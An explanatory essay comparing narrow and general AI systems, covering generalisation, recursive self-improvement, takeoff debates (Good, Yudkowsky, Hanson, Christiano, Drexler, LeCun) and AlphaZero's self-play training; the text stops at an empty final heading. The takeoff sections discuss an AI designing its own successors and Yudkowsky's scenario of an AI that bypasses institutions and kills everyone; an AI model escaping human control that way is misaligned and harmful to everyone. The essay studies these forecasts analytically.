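# General and narrow AI systems compared: how each generalises, how each improves itself, and what that means for forecasts

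## What "general", "narrow" and "self-improving" mean

Researchers have long sorted AI systems into narrow and general. A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or ranking search results, and can do nothing else until someone rebuilds or retrains it. A general system is a single trained system that handles many different tasks, including some its makers did not prepare it for. For most of the field's history, almost every system that worked well was narrow. The best-known systems of the 2020s, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general to a considerable degree, and the companies that make them now use them to help build the next ones.

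Forecasts of AI depend heavily on two claims about general systems. The first is that training a system on one skill, such as mathematics, makes it better at others too. The second is that a system able to do many things can also do AI research, and so take part in the loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines. Both claims are about how actual systems behave, and don't follow from the meaning of the word "general". People who argue over them often use the same words for different things.

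### What happens when the task changes

The simplest way to tell a narrow system from a general one is to change the task. A chess engine cannot even represent a Go position. A chatbot that has just translated a letter can then look for a bug in a program, and will often find it.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) turns this into a scale. A tic-tac-toe program that runs through every possible board is at the bottom. It does not generalise at all, because no board can be new to it. "Local" generalisation, the next level, means handling new examples of a known task, as when a classifier tells cats from dogs in photographs outside its training set. "Broad" generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. "Extreme"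 generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet put only humans, and possibly some other animals, at that level.

Chollet separates situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers, because an engineer who foresees a situation and writes a rule for it has done the generalising for the machine. This distinction matters more now than it did in 2019. The training data of today's models includes much of the public internet, and *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes how specialist vendors turn professional expertise into practice tasks for them. A model that passes a law exam may therefore have trained on many law exams. Whether developers had prepared a model for a particular task has to be checked case by case.

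Generality also comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, as general-purpose, even though it cannot write a sentence. Researchers can adapt models that predict protein structure to other tasks within the same science, such as predicting how proteins interact or finding where small molecules bind. Leading language models can do a far wider range of tasks, but their abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as this is usually described. In February 2026 they matched experts on law and chemistry exams but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

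The European Commission needs a legal definition and draws the line elsewhere. Its guidelines classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. AlphaFold 3 generates none of these, so it doesn't qualify. Neither definition is mistaken, because generality is a matter of degree and the two bodies divide it at different points. An argument that depends on the exact dividing point is probably weak.

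### General methods with narrow products

A learning algorithm is a procedure for training, and a trained system is the result. The algorithm can be general when the system is not, and treating them as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion. The standard example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. One training method produced superhuman players of chess, shogi and Go, but each player was a separate network that could play only its own game. The Go network used nothing that the chess network had learned.

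Results like these are evidence that one recipe can replace a lot of hand-crafted expertise. People sometimes also cite them as evidence that general systems beat specialised ones, but they don't show whether practice at chess would make any system better at Go, let alone at chemistry. Chollet traces this mistake to our habit of inferring broad ability from skilled play, which works well enough with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some broader ability to learn it. A machine may play well because its engineers had that ability, so we can't safely make the same inference about the machine.

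Large language models are different because they use one set of trained weights for many tasks. Training on one subject can therefore help or harm performance on another, an effect called transfer.

### Some working vocabulary

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict how a passage of text continues. This stage is called pre-training, and it gives the model its broad base of information. Later stages shape what the model does with that information. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a more specific set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. These later stages used to add only modestly to the computing power used in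 pre-training, but according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), they have begun to match and even overtake it.

A scaffold, or harness, is the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. With a scaffold, a model can run a program, read the error message and try again, instead of stopping after one answer. People call this combination an agent. Sunehag points out that when people say a model can do something, they sometimes mean the weights alone and sometimes the whole workflow. The same weights might fail on a single try but succeed when the scaffold draws a hundred answers and keeps one that passes a test. Anyone comparing narrow and general systems has to account for this, since the scaffold of a supposedly general system can contain plenty of task-specific engineering.

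A verifier is an automatic check that says whether an answer is right. The rules of a game, a set of program tests or a proof checker can serve as one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word for checks that come with a guarantee, and calls a model that grades other models' work a "judge". Program tests fall between the two, because a faulty program can pass tests that aren't strict enough. The survey observes that self-improvement has been strongest where the checking is strongest, and weakest where a model has to assess itself unaided.

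A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Benchmarks are easy to run and reproduce. They are also easy to prepare for, which is Chollet's main complaint about them, and adding tasks does not help much if developers know them all in advance. Benchmarks also stop registering improvement once scores are near the maximum. In SWE-bench, for example, a model is given a real codebase and a real bug report and has to fix the bug. *When AI builds itself*, an essay the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that SWE-bench scores went from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years.

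### Elo ratings

Competitive games have no maximum mark, so players receive ratings relative to one another. The usual method takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. It gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

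where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Suppose A stands 400 points above B. The exponent is then −1, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Equal ratings give 0.5, and an 800-point gap gives about 0.99.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant the organisers choose. With K at 20, a favourite who leads by 400 points gains about 2 points for winning and drops about 18 for losing.

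The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone in a pool of players leaves every prediction the same. The zero point is therefore a convention of that pool, and subtracting a rating in one pool from a rating in another is meaningless. For example, a 2,700 among chess engines can't be compared with a 2,700 on a programming-contest website. This applies even within one game. Engines that play only each other form a different pool from human players, and the gap between the two groups' ratings has no meaning without enough games between them.

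### Three kinds of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" covers at least three activities that have rather little in common.

One kind of self-improvement is practice within a fixed task. The system produces its own attempts, a verifier or an opponent scores them, and training shifts the weights towards what worked. In self-play, the purest form, copies of the system compete and their games become the training data. Language models also train this way, for instance on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

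A system can also improve itself by editing its own scaffold or tools. The weights can stay the same while the surrounding code changes, including the prompts, the search procedure and the stored notes. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), an early experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4, took a program that used the model to improve other programs and applied it to the program's own code.

The last is contributing to the research that produces a successor, such as by writing training code, running experiments or preparing data. "Self" is used loosely here, since the improved system is a different one. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this the "easy" sense of the phrase. Its "hard" sense is an AI that redesigns its own workings while keeping its memories and goals.

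Which of these can be recursive? Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, offer a compact way to put the question. They write any improvement process as

$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

where $X$ is the thing under improvement at round $k$, $\Phi$ is the feedback, and $I$ is the improver, meaning whatever proposes, tests and accepts changes. If $I$ stays the same from round to round, the process is repetition, however impressive its results. It becomes recursive when the changes reach $I$ as well. An agent can get much better at fixing other people's bugs without getting any better at finding its own faults. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had already drawn this line between performing better and improving better in the 2000s, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

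*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a less strict definition, which requires only that a system help modify itself, keep the changes and use the revised version for further work and improvement. Sunehag requires considerably more. The successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue with later successors. In principle, one could measure whether a system meets this test. The test also implies that a long run of recursive gains must eventually involve bigger improvements or different inputs, because if an improvement of a given size takes 1,000 steps, that number can fall at most 999 times under the same conditions.

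Practice within a fixed task mostly fails the stricter tests of self-improvement. When AlphaZero learns chess by playing against itself, the procedure that turns games into new weights stays fixed, and getting better at chess does not make it better at designing chess programs. Genewein and colleagues count this self-play as recursive improvement through data, because a better player generates better games to learn from. Their argument has some merit, but they also note that such loops often plateau.

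Editing a scaffold is closer to self-improvement, because the edited code can also be the code that makes the next edit. The underlying model still limits the gains, though. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* does not claim full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed.

Research on a successor can be fully recursive, because the weights, training methods, data and verifiers can all change and the successor can take over the research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that this loop can run through a whole research organisation, including its people, rather than a single program. It adds that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself show that the process is recursive. Anthropic calls the process recursive only when an AI designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says of that stage, "We are not there yet."

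Faster progress does not prove recursive self-improvement. Sunehag describes a laboratory in which agents take over work from researchers, so each improvement takes fewer human hours but more computation. If human hours were the bottleneck, the next model arrives sooner, even though each improvement may take more total work than before.

A general model can edit its own code because it can program and run experiments, whereas a chess network can only play chess. Narrow tools have still helped improve later AI systems by searching for better network designs and assisting with chip design. But each of these tools works on one component, and people have to do the rest.

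### Three questions for every case

The best evidence on whether skill carries over to new tasks comes from comparing the same model with and without some piece of training, on tasks which that training left out. It is much weaker evidence when a general model outperforms a narrow one, because the general model has often had more data and computing power as well, and sometimes a scaffold that engineers built for that test.

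To find out whether improvement leads to further improvement, someone has to give the improved system the job of making improvements and compare it with its predecessor at that job on the same budget. Rising scores alone cannot show whether this is happening.

A self-improving system's performance curve can flatten because the task has a ceiling, as in a game where two perfect players would always reach the same result. It can also flatten because the verifier no longer separates good answers from better ones, or because the money for computing ran out. Sometimes the system is still improving but has already reached the benchmark's maximum score.

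## The rival predictions about general systems

People argued about how general AI systems would behave decades before anyone built one. Most of the argument concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Predictions about takeoff are hard to check in advance, but each rests on a view of what general systems are like, and that view has implications for existing systems that can be tested now.

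### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. The argument built on this definition is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
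3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". Premise 1 is true by definition, and hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Step 3 is less secure because Good compares the machine with any one person, while thousands of people contribute to a modern AI system and rely on each other's tools and results. A machine that outperforms each of them might not outperform all of them working together. Many copies of the machine could close that gap, but they would cost money to run.

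Diminishing returns could break step 4. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is one unit better on some scale of ability, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The improvements never stop, but they add up to less than two units. If each improvement is instead nine-tenths the size of the one before, the total stays below ten units. Good's premises don't specify how long each round takes, how quickly the improvements shrink, or whether they shrink at all.

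I. J. Good assumed that his hypothetical machine could do everything, so it could also design machines. A real system might be excellent at AI research and poor at most other work, or the reverse.

### Yudkowsky's case from architecture

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects along with later material. Both expected machine intelligence to make the world economy grow much faster, but they disagreed about whether a single AI project could race ahead of everyone else.

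Yudkowsky thought an AI could "foom", the debate's word for a jump that takes weeks or hours and leaves one AI far more capable than anything around it. In his view, a mind's ability depends mainly on its architecture, or basic design, and a good architecture depends on a few deep insights. He guessed that about ten were missing, and that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind of roughly human ability. If he was right, a project that found the missing insights would not have to wait for bigger computers.

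Yudkowsky also expected breadth to be hard to avoid. Deep Blue could beat people at chess using methods unlike theirs, but research in biology draws on abstraction, long-range planning and forming new hypotheses. He doubted that any system could do such research at a human level without also being able to learn many other jobs.

Yudkowsky argued that the gains would stay with whoever made them first. AI projects in 2008 used very different designs, so an improvement to one was of little use to another. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would each form their own internal concept of an apple, so they could not easily share what they had learned.

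The main evidence for this was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008) imagines two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans and have never seen an intelligence. One of them, the Skeptic, reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with early humans and should therefore be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas, a prediction that proved badly wrong.

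In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a later online exchange, Yudkowsky spelled out what this implies about generality. Evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, but the resulting brain could also do nuclear engineering, which takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and other skills that evolution never selected for. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have opened up a huge range of skills at once. If so, AI developers might come across an equivalent change.

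I think that inference goes through as far as "might"... 

and no further. Human evolution is a single case, and it has another reading. A comment beneath the dialogue points out that genes don't cross between species, so chimpanzees had no way to acquire the human innovation. Among humans, innovations spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far ahead the first group to find one can get. Rival AI companies hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, so they look more like neighbouring human groups than separate species.

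### Hanson's case from accumulated content

Hanson started from the history of tools. Tools can help improve other tools, and a set that does this well may advance quickly for a while. But by Hanson's count, at most three such bursts in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. One that didn't came from Douglas Engelbart, who set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had a long lead in perhaps the most powerful technology of the century, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

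Hanson reasoned that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He thought the same was true of minds, because most of what makes people capable is "content", the enormous stock of knowledge, habits and methods that earlier generations left behind. An AI would need a great deal of content too, and a clever architecture trained on raw data would not make up for lacking it. So Hanson expected many developers with different specialities to trade parts and improvements and grow richer together.

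Hanson also used this to think about concentration. A leading firm gets further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, but its lead shrinks when information leaks, competitors use common standards, or firms need inputs from one another. He expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as car and computer designs had, and sharing to become easier as that happened.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had barely sped up Engelbart's own engineering. On this account, recursion is a matter of degree. Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss measuring it by how much chip progress would change if engineers at the chip maker Intel had far more or far less computing power. Yudkowsky also granted that a self-improving system need not produce a sharply rising curve, since the returns may be too weak.

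### How the 2008 predictions have fared

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through the book looking for predictions that later events could help to settle. It treats five as fairly clear:

| Question | Who did better, according to the scorer |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
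| Would AI arrive before computer emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes, though neither was confident |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would improvements in one AI project help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Did algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |

The scorer concludes that Hanson did a little better, but accepts that the result could be read as anything from a rough tie to a clear win for Hanson. The question of computing power probably matters most. Progress from 2012 onwards depended on enormous increases in computing power, which someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would not have expected.

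Other questions were too vague to judge. Yudkowsky has since said that systems like GPT-3 support his side, because a simple design generalised widely, but the scorer found no clear prediction in the book that simple designs would do so. On the importance of human content, Yudkowsky pointed in 2017 to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. The scorer counters that language models train on a large share of everything people have written. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on data, more than for work on architecture.

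This is a small sample. One person chose the predictions, skim-read parts of a 700-page book, and could not score either man's forecast of takeoff itself. Readers disputed some of the scores. One was surprised to see Hanson win on sharing between AI systems, since two language models can train on each other's outputs but have no good way to exchange their internal representations. The same objection applies to sharing improvements, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch instead of reusing old ones. Another reader gave Yudkowsky clear credit for expecting very general architectures, and Hanson credit for foreseeing the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell to the world.

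That last division seems about right. A large language model has the breadth that Yudkowsky expected from a single design, and it got much of that breadth from the accumulated human content that Hanson said such a system would need.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees that AI will eventually transform the world very quickly. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before then. He expects weaker systems to have already changed the world radically by that point. His test for a "slow" takeoff is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

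"Slow" is misleading here. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Christiano argues that before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one. Spending half as much as it would take to train a system that could take over the world, six months earlier, should produce a system that earns huge profits, so investors would fund it. The argument depends on ability rising fairly smoothly with effort, and on people noticing when it does.

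The chimpanzees are an obvious problem for this view. Christiano replies that evolution was selecting for reproduction, not for the ability to build power plants. Developers want useful systems, so if generality is useful they will pursue it early, while their systems are still weak. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises this reply, though its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The disagreement is partly about whether developers might miss simple, powerful changes, as evolution apparently did. A comment on that post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, defends Christiano on the grounds that a talent for culture may have done little for an animal's immediate fitness but is directly useful to anyone building a useful machine.

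Yudkowsky argues that a technology can differ only slightly from what came before and still produce very different results. AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend of progress in computer Go. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to a nuclear reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows. Starting from a million neutrons, 10,000 generations leave about 45 in the first case and about 22 billion in the second.

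The comparison shows that a tiny difference in design can produce a very large difference in outcome, but not that the change would be fast. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, whereas new AI models take months to develop. With one generation a month, a factor of 1.001 would mean growth of 1.2 per cent a year. The change would look more sudden the faster the factor rose and the shorter the generations became.

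Yudkowsky also objects to using world output as the measure. Regulators and other institutions limit how fast much of the economy can change, and an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes months. He expects output to stay roughly on trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore those institutions appears, at which point he expects it to kill everyone. Gradual improvement in AI could also fail Christiano's test if businesses adopted the technology slowly enough.

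Historical data gives some support to Christiano's prediction. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Such sudden accelerations have been very rare, though estimates of output in 4000 BC are rough.

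### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone would need a single general agent. His alternative, "comprehensive AI services", is a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Some would do AI research that improves the others. The collection could then become extremely capable, and improve quickly, without any one system redesigning itself or pursuing a goal of its own.

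Drexler's claim is about the products of AI development, and it is compatible with general methods succeeding, because a general method can produce narrow products, as AlphaZero's training method did. People who want surgery done well will pay for a system that is good at surgery, and they gain little if it can also write poetry. Bounded jobs are also easier to supervise, because people can check what passes between services and approve the important steps.

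Current practice only partly fits Drexler's view. Businesses sell many bounded AI products, but many of these run on the same few general models. His view would have more support if developers found that separate specialist systems were cheaper or more reliable than one model used for every role.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, went further in December 2025 and dismissed the idea of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human intelligence only seems general to us because we rarely notice the tasks we can't do. He used chess to show how specialised we are, since playing it well means searching a vast tree of possible moves and human memory is too small to do this.

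LeCun and his collaborators have since developed this into a case for building specialists. They say evolution fitted humans to a small range of problems, so matching humans is an odd target for machines. Training one system on many tasks can make it worse at some of them, when the tasks compete for the same capacity or require conflicting changes to the weights. Planning is hopelessly slow in the worst case, which a specialist can avoid by dealing with fewer kinds of situation. Even some large "general" models route each input to a specialised subset of their weights. Their example of success is AlphaFold, which concentrated on protein structure.

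They do not want engineers to return to writing expert knowledge into programs by hand. A system can learn about proteins entirely from data and still be a specialist. They propose aiming for a system that can quickly learn to exceed humans at any useful task, and they would measure it by how fast it learns. This is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, though they object to calling it general.

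Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A general system only has to learn to solve a very wide range of problems, whereas a universal one would be best at every conceivable problem. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly, given that their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

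Hassabis also argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, able in principle to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This part of his reply is weaker than the point about hunter-gatherers inventing chess and building airliners, which describes something that finite brains did. An ordinary laptop can run any program given enough memory, but we can't predict from that what it will learn by next year.

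### Does the no-free-lunch theorem favour specialists?

LeCun's side also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search, where a method tries options one at a time and sees how each scores. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$ that never try the same option twice,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

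Here $f$ runs over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of options, and $d_m$ is the list of scores a method sees in its first $m$ tries. No method therefore beats any other on average across all possible problems, so a method that does well on some must do badly on others.

A similar result holds for prediction. For example, suppose each of ten days is either wet or dry, which allows 1,024 possible sequences. One forecaster always predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and another always predicts the opposite. Each makes nine forecasts and, averaged over all 1,024 sequences, gets 4.5 right.

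Now suppose the weather changes at most once in the ten days. Only 20 sequences fit, and across them the first forecaster averages 8.1 correct forecasts and the second 0.9. The tie disappears as soon as the world has a regularity that happens to suit one forecaster's method.

The theorem also holds for some smaller collections of problems, but only if shuffling the inputs of any problem in the collection produces another problem in the collection. Weather that changes only once fails this condition, since shuffling the days usually produces several changes. Real tasks fail it too, because nearby pixels in a photograph tend to match, sentences follow grammar, and physical laws hold from one day to the next.

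*Surprised by Brains* makes the same point informally. The Believer explains that brains outpace evolution because "the search space is compressible", meaning that testing a few designs reveals something about untested ones. A reader objected that the space of all possible programs has no such structure. Another replied that programmers work in a small, well-organised part of that space and have done very well there.

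The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world, but not how narrow those assumptions have to be. A system could rely on regularities that physics, language and computer code have in common. It would then be specialised relative to all conceivable problems, but still general across the ones people care about. Whether one system should handle both proteins and laundry depends on how much the two kinds of training help or hurt each other, and on what the combined system costs. Those questions need experiments, and LeCun's argument about competing tasks is much more relevant to them than the theorem is.

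### The ladder of generality

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), accept that AI is becoming more general but expect the effects to arrive slowly. They describe progress in methods as a "ladder of generality", where each rung reduces the effort people need to make a computer do something new. Early machines needed different hardware for each task. Programmable computers needed only a new program, machine learning needed only examples, and a language model may need only an instruction.

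*AI as Normal Technology* describes climbing the ladder as only the beginning. It distinguishes invention, which produces new methods, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Narayanan's slides of the same title give language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of an innovation. The slides stress that the gap between models and products is large, and that model tests are weak evidence that a product is useful.

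Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to trail capability by decades, because institutions and regulators change slowly. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, they argue that buying more chips won't speed this up.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair. Electricity also spread slowly, but unlike AI, it couldn't help invent its own successor. An AI company that uses its own models for research is both developer and customer, so few outside institutions need to change before it benefits. Slow adoption in hospitals would do little to slow that research, although research has delays of its own, such as waiting for experiments and new computing hardware.

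Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky that institutions will delay AI's effects on the economy. They expect institutions to keep restraining what AI can do to the world, whereas Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to bypass those institutions.

### The predictions side by side

Few of these writers addressed every question, and several entries below are inferences from their broader arguments.

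| Position | Transfer between skills | Simplicity of design | Specialists or generalists | Speed | Concentration in one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Assumes a machine that can do everything | No prediction | Generalist | Explosive once it starts | No prediction |
| Yudkowsky | Very wide, once the core design is right | Simple, resting on a few deep insights | Generalist | Weeks or hours | High |
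| Hanson | Limited, since skill needs accumulated content | Many parts and thousands of small insights | Specialists that trade | Fast for the whole economy, with no local jump | Low |
| Christiano | Widens gradually | No single missing ingredient | No firm prediction | A few years of visible acceleration | Moderate, with rivals close behind |
| Drexler | Shared components, with separate products | General building blocks in many bounded services | Specialists | Possibly fast | No single dominant agent, though ownership could vary |
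| LeCun | Limited and sometimes harmful | Modular, with a variety of designs | Specialists that learn quickly | Slower than most AI companies expect | No clear prediction |
| Hassabis | Wide | One architecture that can learn many things | Generalist, with some specialisation | No prediction in this exchange | No prediction |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Grows rung by rung | Each method builds on earlier ones | General methods, with products that need tailoring | Decades in the most consequential fields | No clear prediction |

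## Board games: self-taught engines and general language models

Board games allow an unusually clean comparison between narrow and general systems, because the rules are exact, every game has a result, and strong opponents are easy to find. Since 2017, programs have been able to teach themselves chess or Go to a superhuman level without training on any human games. General language models can also play chess, though it makes up very little of their training, and they play far worse than these programs.

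IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring each one with a formula that experts had written by hand. The same approach failed in Go. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and that experts expected to wait at least another decade for one that could beat the best professionals. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo had started by learning from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none when it appeared in October 2017. Two months later, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

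### How the loop works

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. A neural network takes in a position and outputs two things: a probability for each possible move, and a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end.
2. A tree search uses those outputs to look ahead. It plays out hundreds of short simulated lines, and favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has hardly tried.
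3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. It does this for both sides until the game ends.
4. The rules of the game settle who won. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The improvement comes from the gap between steps 1 and 2. A move chosen after looking ahead is usually better than a first guess, so the network can learn from the search results. After training, the network can immediately guess moves it previously needed a search to find, and the next search starts from better guesses. The gap can be very large. In DeepMind's ratings of Go programs, the final AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone.

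The quantity that training tries to make small, called the loss, is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, $z$ is the result of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the network's estimate of that result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$.

The second term compares the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with the search's move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Suppose there are three legal moves. The network gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The term is then about 1.18. If the two sets of probabilities had matched exactly, it would have been about 0.80, the lowest value possible for that search result. In the last term, $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights and $c$ is a small constant.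 This term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

AlphaZero was given the exact rules, but no human games or hand-written advice about good play. The rules let its search simulate any line of play and let the program score millions of finished games automatically.

### What the training runs achieved

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps on each game it learned. Each step used 4,096 positions, for a total of about 2.9 billion per game learned.

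| Game | Program overtaken, and when | Self-play games in the full run | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo, after less than 2 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 8 hours | 21 million | 60 wins and 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

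People often quote the four hours without mentioning the hardware. Some 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated the games and another 64 trained the network. A single such chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. A good part of the speed therefore came from the amount of hardware, though it is still remarkable next to the decades that people spent refining chess engines.

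Once trained, AlphaZero also examined far fewer chess positions than Stockfish, 80,000 a second compared with 70 million, because its network steered the search towards promising moves.

### Why the curves flatten

AlphaZero's Elo curves rise steeply at first and then more slowly. In chess, this is partly because Elo ratings are calculated from game results. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a strong player can draw against an even stronger one. AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, but its score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. In shogi, where draws are rare, it scored 91 per cent against Elmo, a lead of about 400 points.

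The training loop itself also limits improvement. As the network's guesses get closer to the search's choices, the network has less to learn from the search. A network of fixed size can also learn only so much, and the search runs the same number of simulations per move throughout training.

Go helps to separate these explanations because it has almost no draws and the curve flattens there too. DeepMind trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days, and it became much stronger than the three-day version. The three-day curve had therefore flattened while stronger play was still possible. Further progress came from more computing power and a bigger network, which people had to decide to provide.

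### One recipe, three networks

Silver and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. A network trained on one game could not then play another, because the inputs and outputs differ. The Go network takes in a 19-by-19 grid of stones and outputs a probability for each of the 361 points, plus one for passing. The chess network takes in an 8-by-8 board with six kinds of piece on each side and outputs probabilities for moves from one square to another. Someone could design a shared format and train a single network on all three games, but Silver and colleagues didn't try this.

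Better play improved the training data but not the training procedure. Nothing in the loop could change the size of the network, the number of simulations, the loss function or how training adjusted the weights.

DeepMind's researchers changed the training procedure between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win at least 55 per cent of its games against the previous best before it took over self-play. AlphaZero always used the latest network instead. AlphaGo Zero also got extra training data by rotating and reflecting Go positions, which AlphaZero couldn't do because rotating a chess position changes its meaning.

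### The 2017 exchange

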